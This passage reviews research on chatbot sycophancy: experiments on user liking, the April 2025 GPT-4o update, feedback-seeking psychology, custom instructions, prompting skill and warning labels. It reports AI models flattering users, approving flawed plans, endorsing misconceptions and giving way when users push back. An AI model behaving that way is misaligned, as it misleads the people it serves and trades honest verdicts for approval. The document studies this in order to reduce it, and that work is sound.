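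Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. When asked whether they wanted the same chatbot in a later conversation, they were also less likely to choose the more sycophantic one again, but the evidence for this was weak (p < 0.10). They had a small incentive to choose truthfully, since one such choice took effect for a random 1% of them.

The ordinary chatbot reduced participants' errors on questions with a correct answer by 0.12 standard deviations. It also moved people away from their initial leanings, which narrowed the gap between those leaning in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version had no significant effect on that gap. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap.

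These results fit together if approval rises as a model moves from blame to ordinary validation, then levels off or falls. Cheng and colleagues compared the two ends of that range. Ibrahim and colleagues started from a model with the validation removed, so adding it raised approval. Naveed and Fain added sycophancy to models that already had plenty, as did Conlon and Schwardmann, who suggest that today's products may already be near users' "bliss point". If so, a company would gain little by making its chatbot more sycophantic but could lose approval by making it more candid.

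The tasks may explain some of the difference too. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study could often earn money by deciding well, so an uninformative chatbot could cost them money. People consulting a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend faced no such penalty.

### Visible flattery can reduce trust

The effect of agreement can also depend on whether it comes with compliments. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) varied the two separately in an experiment with 224 people. The chatbot either complimented the user or spoke neutrally, and either shifted its position towards the user's or kept its own. Shifting made users find the chatbot less authentic and trust it less when it also complimented them, but had the opposite effect when it spoke neutrally.

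The shift may have looked like an attempt to please when it came with compliments, and like an honest change of mind when the manner was neutral. Cheng and colleagues found a hint of the same pattern in their first experiment, where sycophancy raised trust in the adviser's integrity less when the reply sounded like a close friend than when it sounded like a machine. A blunt preset that removes compliments but leaves the agreement could therefore make users trust a flattering verdict more.

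People can also lose trust when a model agrees with them about facts. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people did a task with a chatbot, and some got one that went along with false answers. Those participants relied on it only 58% of the time and reported less trust afterwards, while the others trusted theirs more. Factual errors are easier to catch than a biased verdict on a quarrel, which may explain why trust fell here and rose in the studies of personal conflict.

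Sun measured trust, which belongs in the same category as liking. *Flattering to Deceive* also observed whether people relied on the model, which is closer to choice. The table lists what the four larger studies measured. None of them measured whether people endorsed the answers after reflecting on them.

| Study | What the sycophantic model was compared with | Liking | Choosing it again |
|---|---|---|---|
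| Cheng and colleagues | A disapproving model | Higher | Higher, as a stated intention |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral model and a challenging one | Higher | 54.6% picked it out of three |
| Naveed and Fain | An ordinary model and an objective one | Same as the ordinary model; higher than the objective one for respect and satisfaction | Not measured |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary model | Lower | Slightly lower, with a small incentive |

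*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes trials with 3,534 people, some of whom used AI models that sought a relationship with them. Over four weeks, these users found the models less pleasant to use, yet became more attached and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their psychological and social health did not noticeably improve. Seeking a relationship is different from sycophancy, but the result is a reason not to treat repeat use as proof that a product serves its users well.

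Surveys of what people value come closer to measuring what they endorse. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other quality they wanted from AI. But someone can value truthfulness in general and still be glad that a chatbot went easy on their business plan.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how these kinds of preference can differ. Before releasing it, OpenAI ran A/B tests, in which it gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. The results were favourable. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. Users soon complained, sharing examples of ChatGPT praising poor ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

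The earlier invented example of 200 business plans, half of them good, shows how a test could favour the worse adviser. Suppose every user gives a thumbs-up for praise and a thumbs-down for criticism:

| Setting | Thumbs-up out of 200 | Correct verdicts out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 175 | 115 |
| Candid | 105 | 165 |

The default wins the test by 70 thumbs-up but gives 50 fewer correct verdicts. Each user sees only the verdict on their own plan, not the other 199, so no one can tell that the default praises nearly everything. Real users are less predictable, and many would welcome a warning that saved them money. But when preference training is based on ratings of single answers, raters also can't see whether the model praises nearly everything.

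The people who complained had seen the pattern, often by comparing examples online, so their complaints resemble a refusal to endorse it on reflection. The complaints do not prove that users who had liked the update changed their minds, because those users may have been largely different people. OpenAI also had to consider its reputation, so its decision does not show what most users wanted.

### The protest over GPT-4o's removal

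Four months later, users made the opposite complaint. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people asked for the older model back. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days.

The protest is evidence of what people chose and perhaps of what some of them endorsed, since they had used both models, had time to compare them and publicly defended the older one. But the GPT-4o they wanted back was not the April version, which was the most sycophantic. Some may have objected to losing a familiar tool without warning, or may have preferred GPT-4o for particular work. Warmth and sycophancy are also easy to confuse during a conversation, so a person who misses feeling understood may not realise that unearned agreement was part of it.

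The April complaints and the August protest are compatible, because people can object to absurd praise and still want a companionable chatbot, as one would expect from the experiments on visible flattery and ordinary validation. Neither episode shows how many users felt either way.

### Parakhin's account of user profiles

Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, recalled that his team originally planned to let people see and edit the profiles that a chatbot's memory feature wrote about them. People reacted badly to being told, for example, that they had narcissistic tendencies, so the team hid the profiles. Parakhin linked that sensitivity to the training that made models so sycophantic.

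This is one person's recollection, and no published figures support it. It doesn't show how many people objected or whether the descriptions were accurate. A chatbot has little basis for diagnosing someone's personality from their messages, so some of the anger may have been justified.

His account also concerns a harder kind of frankness than most users would ask for. Someone told "The van loses £15 a day" can check the sum and fix the plan, whereas "You have narcissistic tendencies" is a criticism of the person, who can't easily verify it or quickly do much about it. Cheng and colleagues draw on research suggesting that people get satisfaction from believing they are good and honourable, and a verdict on someone's character threatens that belief. If Parakhin is right, the reactions he saw would be strongest for advice about relationships and moral disputes, where a candid answer often has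 to say something about the user.

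## Why people seldom ask for criticism

A person can find flattery tiresome and still never ask a chatbot what is wrong with their work. Researchers have studied how people ask for feedback, or "feedback seeking", since the early 1980s, mostly among employees who could ask a manager or colleague how they were doing.

### The costs of asking

In 1983, Ashford and Cummings proposed that employees weigh the value of feedback against the drawbacks of asking for it. *Reflections on the looking glass* (Ashford, Blatt and VandeWalle) later grouped two decades of research by three motives. The instrumental motive (reaching a goal) encourages people to ask, while the ego motive (protecting one's self-worth) and the image motive (looking competent to others) usually discourage it. *A self-motives perspective on feedback-seeking behavior* (Anseel, Lievens and Levy, 2007) reviewed 40 studies and found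 evidence for all three.

Ashford and Northcraft (1992), in *Conveying More (or Less) Than We Realize*, tested the image motive on 67 students. Each student played a manager answering ten office memos on a computer and could request written comments after each answer. Some worked alone. Others sat near two observers, who could see on a large screen when the student asked for comments but could not read the comments themselves. The researchers also told some students how often others had asked. The table shows the average number of requests out of ten.

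| What students heard about others | Alone | With observers | With observers judging their character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others rarely ask | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Nothing | 7.6 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Others usually ask | 7.9 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Average | 6.5 | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The comments came from the computer and only the student could read them, so students were deterred by others seeing them ask. Students who were observed also reported feeling more nervous about asking. Beliefs about how often others asked mattered even more than being observed. Students who had heard that others rarely asked made fewer than four requests even when alone. Each cell of the table covers only a handful of students, so the averages are more reliable than the individual figures.

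The fear of looking bad may be partly mistaken. In a second study, 312 managers at a college read about a worker who approached them after giving a presentation. When the worker had an excellent record, asking for feedback improved their impression of him.

### Self-enhancement, self-verification and avoidance

People can also avoid criticism to protect their opinion of themselves. According to self-enhancement theory, they want information that lets them think well of themselves. The psychologist William Swann proposed in his self-verification theory that people want information that confirms what they already believe about themselves, even if it is unflattering.

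If a novelist thinks her dialogue is weak, self-enhancement would lead her to avoid the subject, while self-verification might lead her to ask about it and expect a bad verdict. Either way, she is not trying to find out whether it is weak. Psychologists call that third aim self-assessment, and it is the one that requires candour.

Anseel and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Sedikides that compared all three motives. Participants chose which questions to ask themselves when deciding whether they had a particular trait. Self-enhancement influenced their choices most, followed by self-verification and then self-assessment. Because participants were questioning themselves, the result is only indirect evidence about what people would ask someone else.

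Both theories should apply to chatbots, because they concern a person's opinion of themselves rather than their reputation. A chatbot's criticism may hurt less if the user doesn't respect its judgement, but the criticism is then also worth less to them. Anseel and colleagues report that people seek feedback more from sources they find credible.

People sometimes turn down useful information even when it is free. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in their review *Information Avoidance*, call this active avoidance if the person knows the information is available. They give the example of investors, who check their portfolios less often after the market falls. Some chatbot users may be avoiding criticism in the same way, since asking for the flaws in a draft takes only seconds. But users who take the chatbot's praise for an honest verdict are not actively avoiding criticism, because they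 don't know there is any to ask for.

### Asking a machine

Asking a machine for criticism should do much less harm to a person's image than asking another person. Research from before chatbots supports this. Anseel and colleagues cite three studies from 1993 and 1994 in which people sought more feedback when they could request or receive it by computer.

More recent studies find that people are also less guarded with AI. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes experiments by Eric So and colleagues at MIT and the University of Chicago. In one, 965 people imagined having a problem such as heavy credit card debt. Most preferred to explain it to a human adviser, except when the cause was embarrassing, such as frivolous spending. In another, people described an embarrassing problem of their own, and 33% of those writing to a human justified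 their behaviour, compared with 15% of those writing to an AI. People interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) felt less pressure when asking AI for help with communication, and some worried less about annoying anyone with too many questions, but many called AI a last resort.

These studies are about admitting to a problem or asking for help, which is different from asking for criticism. Someone might tell a chatbot about their debts more readily than they would tell a bank clerk, but still not ask it whether their new budget is foolish.

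People can also start to worry about their image again when someone else is watching. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. The workers followed the recommendations less often when an evaluator could see that they were relying on them, and their performance fell. An employee whose manager can read their chats may similarly hesitate to ask an AI what is wrong with a report.

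Chess offers a closer test of whether people want criticism from a machine. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) studied 52,251 people who played against bots on Lichess, a chess site. After each game, players could ask a chess program far stronger than any human to review every move for free. They had an estimated 21% chance of requesting a review after a win but only 11% after a loss, although they could often have learned more from a loss. More skilled players were more willing to review their losses.

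This suggests that people remain reluctant to hear criticism even when it is easy to get and nearly private. But Riedl and Bogert assumed, without testing, that asking the program carried no social penalty. Some players may also have skipped reviewing a loss because they already knew which move had lost them the game.

When the researchers adjusted for changes in players' motivation and effort over time, the gap largely disappeared. The adjusted estimate was slightly positive in one version of their model and slightly negative in another. If the adjustment is right, the reluctance depends more on a player's state of mind than on a fixed dislike of criticism. However, the method assumes that recent defeats affect requests only by making another defeat more or less likely. That assumption might be wrong, because players on a losing streak might avoid reviews because of the streak itself.

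A desire for comfort does not fully explain why people seldom ask chatbots for criticism. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people how important different kinds of support would be when discussing a personal situation with either an AI or someone close to them. People valued understanding (d = 0.77) and validation (d = 0.64) considerably more from humans, but valued practical advice and new perspectives about equally from both.

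Flattery may nevertheless make people less likely to seek criticism elsewhere. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 592 people, those who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly than those who had talked to a neutral one that they had discussed their situation enough (d = 0.26). They also expected it to take slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (d = 0.18). The researchers measured these expectations straight after the chat and did not check whether participants later talked to that person.

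None of these studies counted how often people asked a chatbot for criticism. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who sought relationship advice from chatbots on five consecutive days, but measured outcomes such as closeness, reliance and willingness to share personal information. Researchers could test this more directly by adapting the memo experiment to let people ask for either the strengths or the weaknesses of their own writing. They could then vary whether a person or a chatbot replied, and whether anyone else could see the request.

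### What people ask Claude for

For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. An automated classifier identified about 38,000 of these (6%) in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, for example with questions beginning "Should I…?" Of those, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance.

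Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the conversations on whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position under challenge, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. Willison quotes the resulting sycophancy rates of 9% overall, 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. By these figures, relationships accounted for about a third of all sycophantic conversations, and Anthropic focused on them when training newer models to be less sycophantic.

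The grades are imperfect because one Claude model judged other Claude models' answers, and Anthropic's staff checked only a small subset by hand. The spirituality figure is especially hard to interpret, because excessive agreement is difficult to define when nobody can verify the belief.

Anthropic did not report how many users asked for a frank opinion. A user who asks "Should I take the job?" is requesting a verdict but has not said whether they want a candid one. In a few of the company's examples, people sought validation, though these examples do not show how common such requests are. One user wanted Claude to praise their writing and eventually asked it to estimate their intelligence from it. Others asked Claude to help them find romantic intent in ordinary friendly behaviour.

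The study's closest measure of resistance is how often users pushed back against Claude, which they did in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with 15% on average in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic thinks this pressure, combined with hearing only one side of a story, makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral.

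Pushback is an imperfect measure of resistance to candour. A user who replies "He has already apologised twice" may be correcting an unfair verdict, and another may push back because Claude was too soft. A lack of pushback is also ambiguous, because users have no reason to object to an answer that already flatters them.

More frequent pushback also explains little of the high rate of sycophancy about relationships. Users pushed back in 6 more of every 100 conversations, and sycophancy was 9 percentage points more common when they did. Multiplied together, these figures account for only about half a point of the 16-point gap between the sycophancy rate for relationships and the overall rate. Pushback could explain more if it affected Claude much more strongly in relationship conversations, but the published figures do not show whether it did. The study shows that a sizeable minority of users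 contest Claude's answers, but not how many want or reject a frank view.

### Custom instructions as precommitment

People who would welcome criticism in principle may not want it at the moment they share something they care about. Custom instructions let a user ask for it in advance, while calm, and have the request apply later. Economists call this precommitment. People who expect to be tempted limit their later choices, for example by leaving their credit card at home when they go window-shopping.

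Suppose a novelist who is between projects and has nothing at stake writes a custom instruction in January: "When I share fiction, tell me the most serious problem first, even if I seem pleased with it." In June, she pastes in a manuscript she has come to love and writes, "It's finally finished!" She probably wouldn't ask for criticism that day, but because of the instruction she may get it anyway.

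The cost-value idea shows when the instruction makes a difference. Let v be the value she places on a candid verdict when she shares the book, h the hurt she expects from it, a the effort of asking for criticism and s the effort of switching the instruction off. Without the instruction, she asks for criticism only if v − h is greater than a. With it, she switches it off only if h − v is greater than s. The instruction therefore changes what happens when

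−s < v − h < a

Here are some invented numbers, with v = 10, a = 2 and s = 1:

| Expected hurt (h) | v − h | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | She asks for criticism | She gets criticism |
| 9 | 1 | She does not ask | She gets criticism |
| 14 | −4 | She does not ask | She switches it off |

The instruction helps when she is reluctant to ask for criticism, but not so reluctant that she would open the settings to switch it off. By June she may also not think to switch it off, because she has forgotten what she wrote. The inertia that keeps most people on the default settings then keeps her request for candour in place.

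However, a writer who dreads criticism can easily get around an instruction that tells the model to be candid. She can turn it off, ask for gentleness in her message, or use another chatbot that doesn't have the instruction. She can also argue with the criticism until the model gives in. Or she can keep the manuscript to herself, since the instruction affects how the model answers but can't make her ask.

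Withdrawing a request for criticism would be harder with a friend than with a chatbot. If a user had asked a friend in January to be merciless, she would have to explain in June why she had changed her mind, and that might be embarrassing. Nobody needs to know what she asks a chatbot, so it is easy both to request criticism and to cancel the request.

She could make the instruction harder to override by planning for her later mood: "If I ask you to be gentle, soften the wording but still name the most serious problem." In June, she would then get some of the kindness she wants along with the verdict she wanted in January, though a model might still follow the newer request too broadly. She could also ask a friend to submit the manuscript and send her the reply, so that she couldn't change the settings.

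### Not wanting criticism now

Precommitment is based on the assumption that people know best when they are calm, but they sometimes have a good reason to refuse criticism later. For example, a teacher tells a chatbot in January to challenge all her career decisions. By the time she asks it for encouragement, she has resigned to start a tutoring business, her resignation is final, and her first lesson is the next day.

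A list of reasons she should have kept her job might be accurate, but it could no longer change her decision and could distract her from preparing the lesson. As with the grieving pet owner, the chatbot can comfort her without saying anything false, for example by pointing to her experience and helping her plan the first hour.

A month earlier, the same request for encouragement would have called for a different response, because she could still have kept her job. A warning that she had too few clients might have saved her salary. Anthropic gives a similar example of sycophancy, in which a model tells someone that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call".

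Some criticism is still useful after she has resigned. If she needs insurance before the first lesson and has forgotten to arrange it, the chatbot should tell her that evening. Advice about her prices can probably wait until the weekend. She could write this into her instructions: "Once I've made a decision, don't argue it again unless I ask, but tell me about anything I can still fix in time."

She asked for encouragement, but a researcher who counted requests on a single evening could not tell whether she dislikes criticism or only wants it later. Offering her a frank review of the business a week later would help show which. If she accepted, she had objected only to the timing. If she kept refusing while she could still change her prices and find more pupils, she would look more like the investors who stop checking their portfolios when the market falls.

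## The skill needed to get candid answers

A user who wants criticism still has to know how to get it. They need to be able to notice when an answer is flattering, specify what kind of criticism would help, ask without revealing the answer they hope for, and distinguish sound criticism from criticism the model produced only because they asked for it.

Suppose a dental receptionist wants to resign at the end of September and become a wedding photographer. He has £9,000 saved, spends £1,800 a month and expects to average £1,200 a month from photography. At that rate, his savings would cover the £600 monthly shortfall for 15 months. But most weddings in his area are between May and September. If he earned nothing over the winter, he would run out of money after five months, at the end of February. He doesn't know the trade well enough to see this, so he asks a chatbot what it thinks of his plan.

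### Noticing flattery

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) describes how Reddit users detected sycophancy. Some watched for openings such as "Beautiful" and "Perfect", or for closing offers that began "Would you like me to…" Others noticed ChatGPT contradicting itself, including one user who saw it happen on subjects from dental care to cars. Users also compared its answers with books, search results and earlier versions of ChatGPT, and one advised checking at least three independent sources.

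The first of these cues would not help the receptionist if he got this invented reply:

> The plan balances financial security with professional development. With 15 months of reserves, an autumn transition appears well timed.

The reply approves the worst part of the plan without offering any compliments. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants called the sycophantic and disapproving models objective about equally often. Stanford University (2026) suggests a similar explanation for this result. The models rarely told users they were "right" and tended to use "seemingly neutral and academic language" instead.

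Users may not notice sycophancy even when they can compare two chatbots directly. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students with little experience of machine learning tried to repair two faulty programs, using a different chatbot for each. One chatbot endorsed their misconceptions and the other corrected them, but the two were otherwise similar. The students did worse with the sycophantic one. When asked how the chatbots differed, 12 students said they had noticed no difference and 5 mentioned things like formatting or tone. Only 7 described anything related to sycophancy, such as agreeableness or a lack of alternative ideas.

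Some students blamed themselves for the difference. One thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because the student had not asked open-ended questions. The students spent only about 15 minutes with each chatbot, so more of them might have noticed the sycophancy with longer use.

People recognise sycophancy much better when told what to look for. Participants who rated chatbots on *The Social Sycophancy Scale* gave the highly sycophantic ones far higher scores than the others (d = 2.32). They found uncritical agreement somewhat harder to detect in personal conversations (a 1.53-point gap in scores) than in moral ones (1.97 points). The receptionist could prompt himself similarly by asking after each answer, "Would it have said this about a bad plan too?"

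### Specifying the criticism

Research on how non-experts write prompts began well before the current models. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) cites *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2023) as finding that novices work opportunistically and generalise from a few successes or failures. *An Empirical Categorization of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) cites the same research as evidence that these users were largely inefficient at getting models to do their tasks.

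*Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) describes similar trouble among 16 people who used chatbots to get help with software. Only two broke the task into steps and got the output they wanted. Some did not realise their wording affected the answer, and one thought the chatbot worked like a search engine. Participants called guidelines on prompting "not necessary", because they found it faster to keep trying their own prompts. Models have improved greatly since then, but *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of research on prompting, still describes it as a skilled process that experienced users can find difficult.

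*Personalization in Practice*, by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, is more relevant to writing a standing instruction. In April and May 2025, they asked 1,200 people in the United States to write instructions telling a chatbot which questions to personalise. Some instructions were clear. For instance, 22% of participants did not want personalised answers about work, while 9% wanted them only about work. But many were too vague to act on, such as "Personalize where a unique response is required".

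Wang and colleagues do not report how many instructions were vague. They say only that these occurred "more often", apparently than blanket rules such as always or never personalising, which 41 people wrote. They did not ask anyone to write about candour, but a request to "be honest where it matters" would have the same defect, because it leaves the model to work out where honesty matters.

Users also cannot easily check whether the model has received an instruction. In a second study by Wang and colleagues, 400 people asked their own ChatGPT accounts questions. Among those who had entered their name in the settings, ChatGPT responded that it did not have the name in 39% of cases. Asking the chatbot "Do you know that I want frank answers?" may therefore get a misleading answer.

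The receptionist's first attempt might be "Be honest about my plan to quit." He could be more specific:

> Check whether my savings would last until photography covers my costs. Tell me which assumption would harm the plan most if it were wrong, and how to test it before I resign. If the plan is sound, say so.

He can write this without knowing about the wedding season, but he has to realise that his plan depends on assumptions and could fail if one of them is wrong. Two of the students Bo and colleagues interviewed had a simpler habit of always asking chatbots for alternatives or for the downsides of their ideas.

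### Keeping hopes out of the question

An AI is more likely to agree with users who state their opinion first. *Ask don't tell*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, compared 40 debatable questions with the same questions rewritten as statements of varying certainty. The questions produced almost no sycophancy, while the statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the paper's scale. "I am convinced" drew more sycophancy than "I believe", which drew more than a plain statement. The receptionist would therefore do better to ask "Should I leave my job to become a photographer?" than to say he is convinced he should. The institute gives users similar advice, though it tested only single messages, written for the study, on subjects without a clear right answer.

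A neutral question can still contain the user's hopes. The receptionist's estimate of £1,200 a month looks like a fact, and a model that accepts it will probably approve his budget. Koyuturk and colleagues observed this kind of problem when 60 people with little chatbot experience ranked items by usefulness in survival scenarios, discussed their rankings with GPT-4o and then ranked the items again. The model's advice contained about one more wrong item for every four more in a participant's first ranking. This is a correlation, since the researchers did not assign the mistakes, but it suggests that a user's errors can affect the model's answer through the content of a question as well as its tone.

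One remedy is to leave the estimate out. If the receptionist asks what a new wedding photographer typically earns in each month of the first year, the model has to supply its own figures, and the empty winter months are more likely to come up. He can give it his budget afterwards.

### Judging the criticism

Suppose the chatbot now raises four objections:

| Objection | Can the receptionist check it? |
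|---|---|
| The savings last 15 months only if he averages £1,200 a month from the start | Yes, with simple arithmetic |
| He may earn almost nothing in his first winter | Partly, by asking working photographers when their bookings fall |
| His prices are too low for the local market | Only with some knowledge of the trade |
| He may just be escaping a job he dislikes | Hardly, and the model could say this to almost anyone who resigns |

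The second objection is the one that should delay his resignation. A photographer would see that immediately, but the receptionist might be more troubled by the fourth because it is personal. He consulted the chatbot because he doesn't know the trade, which is also why he struggles to tell which objections matter. A student in the experiment by Bo and colleagues made a similar point, saying that wrong information is easy to spot in a field one knows well but that they couldn't spot it during the task.

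Inexperience can also lead people to reject sound criticism. Another student believed that a program with only six input features could not be overfitting, which means learning its training examples too closely to work well on new ones. The less sycophantic chatbot explained that this was wrong, but the student ignored the explanation and later rated the chatbot unreliable, partly because of that advice.

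Criticism made to order is a further difficulty, because it may tell the user almost nothing. Let h be the probability that a chatbot reports a serious flaw in a bad plan, and f the probability that it reports one in a good plan. If half of all such plans are bad, the chance that a criticised plan really is bad is

h ÷ (h + f)

Here are some invented figures for two ways of asking:

| Request | h | f | Chance that a criticised plan is bad |
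|---|---|---|---|
| "Tear this plan apart" | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| "Is this plan sound? Either answer is fine" | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The receptionist would put the chance at 50% before asking, so criticism from the first request should barely change his mind. Discrimination (D) equals h − f here, which is 0.05 for the first request and 0.60 for the second.

He can't see these rates from a single conversation, but he can make a rough check by opening a new chat and asking for an equally tough case against staying at the dental practice. If both cases sound equally damning, he can learn little from the harshness of the first. Individual objections may still be true, so he should ask what evidence would settle each one and look for it outside the chat.

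### Experience and training

None of these studies measured all four abilities in the same people. If 60% of users had each ability and the abilities were unrelated, about 13% would have all four (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). If the same people had all four abilities, the figure would be 60%. The real figure is probably in between. Some abilities can also partly replace others. For example, a user who always asks neutral questions has less need to notice flattery.

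Experience with AI does not obviously help people notice flattery. Bo and colleagues found that neither how often students used chatbots nor how familiar they were with the field predicted whether they noticed it, though 24 students are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The sycophantic chatbot did less damage to the beliefs of frequent users, so experience may partly protect people even when they do not consciously notice the flattery. The experiment did not test the effect of education, because all the participants were university students.

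Knowledge of the subject appears to matter more. In the survival tasks, participants whose initial rankings were better received better advice and finished with better rankings, so those who most needed correction tended to get the worst advice.

Koyuturk and colleagues also tested whether training could change this. All participants watched a short video that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned general prompting techniques, while the other learned to remove personal assumptions from prompts and to ask for critical evaluation and evidence. These skills are close to the second and third abilities, and asking for evidence helps with the fourth.

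After participants received the specialised training, the model was less likely to repeat their wrong items in the same position (odds ratio 0.26). But it included wrong items from their rankings about as often as before, and their final rankings were no better than the other group's. On one measure, the specialised group's initial advice had followed their mistakes more closely than the other group's had, so part of the improvement may have been a return to normal. Because both groups had heard about sycophancy, the experiment can't show how either kind of training compares with none.

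### Warnings

A warning is easier to provide than a course, but it may not change what users do with flattering advice. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o about a real conflict. One group saw a banner throughout the chat saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A second group saw the same banner with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. A third was told only that the chatbot was AI, and a fourth saw no label.

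The two explicit banners slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and how objective they thought it was (d between 0.11 and 0.18). They did not significantly change how convinced people were that they were right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Participants who saw a banner felt just as understood as those who did not. The results do not rule out a small benefit, because they are compatible with a drop in conviction of about d = 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 the researchers had set as the smallest effect of interest.

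Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning affects people's considered opinion of a chatbot, while flattery influences them by making them feel understood. People may also believe that a bias affects others but not themselves. The receptionist might read the banner, agree that chatbots flatter people, and still think his plan deserved the chatbot's approval.

Warnings worked better against a chatbot that was trying to change people's minds. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 participants that AI models can present information selectively and can be instructed to persuade. Participants then discussed politics with a model that usually argued against their initial view. The warning cut the resulting change in attitudes by about half, or roughly 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling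 people which side the model would argue for made no significant difference. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

The two results may differ because people already want a reason to resist an opposing argument, but not to resist agreement. The subject alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since Ibrahim and colleagues cite another experiment in which warnings failed to reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI caused in political discussions. Orchinik and Rand's success may also have a drawback. They measured resistance to persuasion, not accuracy, and a user who discounts everything a chatbot says will ignore good advice too. Their warning did not significantly lower general trust in AI, but they call for more work on how to make people discerning instead of just sceptical.

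Advice may also still look credible when it carries a disclaimer. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that people rated their trust in paragraphs of advice at 3.94 out of 5 on average, and describes trust as generally high across disclaimer conditions. These ratings do not show whether people would have followed the advice.

### What the companies advise

OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) is a short guide to custom instructions and memory. It suggests telling ChatGPT about one's job and preferred tone and output, and describing the task at hand in the message itself. This advice helps users specify what they want, but none of it concerns flattery or criticism. The most useful example for the receptionist is an instruction to ask clarifying questions when requirements are unclear. ChatGPT might then ask in which months he expects to earn the £1,200.

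Anthropic's recommendation to start a new chat mainly helps the receptionist keep his hopes out of what he asks, but he won't think to do it unless he already suspects a problem. The AI Security Institute's advice also deals with wording. None of this guidance covers how to judge a critique in an unfamiliar field, probably the hardest of the four abilities to teach in a few lines.

### Whether better models need less skill

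Better models may make some of these abilities less important. In the institute's tests, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were less sycophantic than the older GPT-4o. A model can also turn a user's statement into a neutral question, so the user no longer has to. And a capable model might infer from "Be honest about my plan to quit" that the receptionist wants to know whether he will run out of money.

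But following a plain request well is different from following it literally. Claude models faulted sound arguments after Liang and colleagues gave them notes asking for rigour, perhaps because they obeyed too readily. A user who asks such a model to "tear this plan apart" could get worse advice than one who makes no request. A careless request can therefore do more harm with a better model, unless the model also learns when to follow it only in part.

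If flattery becomes rare, missing it will do less harm overall, but users will have fewer chances to learn to notice it. The remaining flattery may also be neutral in tone, since developers can remove compliments more easily than unwarranted approval.

Judging is the ability that better models are least likely to replace. A stronger model may find the winter gap every time, but the receptionist still has to believe it over his own estimate. The student who dismissed the correct warning about overfitting failed at this step. The receptionist could manage without knowing the trade if he had good reason to trust the model, much as patients rely on doctors whose reasoning they can't check. For that, he would need evidence of how often the model is right about plans like his, including good ones.

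Researchers could test how much skill still matters by asking novices and experienced users to judge the same mix of good and bad plans after consulting either an older or a newer model. They would compare how many plans each group judged correctly. If the gap between novices and experienced users shrank with the newer model, better models would be replacing skill. If both groups improved equally, skill would matter as much as before.

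## Whether defaults or users should carry the fix

A custom instruction changes the answers one person gets, while retraining a model changes everyone's. In February 2025, OpenAI's Joanne Jang said that users should not have to engineer their prompts to stop a model from just agreeing with them, according to an article reproduced on techyes.pages.dev. Her remark is the core of a longer argument for fixing sycophancy in the default:

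1. Few users change their settings.
2. The users whom flattery could harm most are the least likely to change them.
3. The controls take skill to use and work only in part.
4. Providers can change the default for everyone.
5. So the default must carry the fix.

OpenAI has never fully chosen between changing the defaults and leaving the fix to users. When it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it promised both to steer the model away from sycophancy and to give users more control over its behaviour. The argument for changing the defaults rests on an unstated premise that a firmer default would do more good than harm, and most objections are to that premise.

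### How much each approach could change

If a share *a* of users adopts a remedy that removes a share *c* of the sycophancy they meet, total sycophancy falls by *a* × *c*. In an invented example, a chatbot gives a million answers, 100,000 of them sycophantic. Either 5% of users adopt an instruction that halves the sycophancy they meet, or the provider changes the default, cutting sycophancy by a fifth for everyone.

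| Remedy | Users affected | Sycophantic answers left | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom instruction | 5% | 97,500 | 2.5% |
| New default | 100% | 80,000 | 20% |
| Both | 5% and 100% | 78,000 | 22% |

The instruction would match the new default only if at least 40% of users adopted it. Even an instruction that removed all sycophancy would need at least 20% of users to adopt it.

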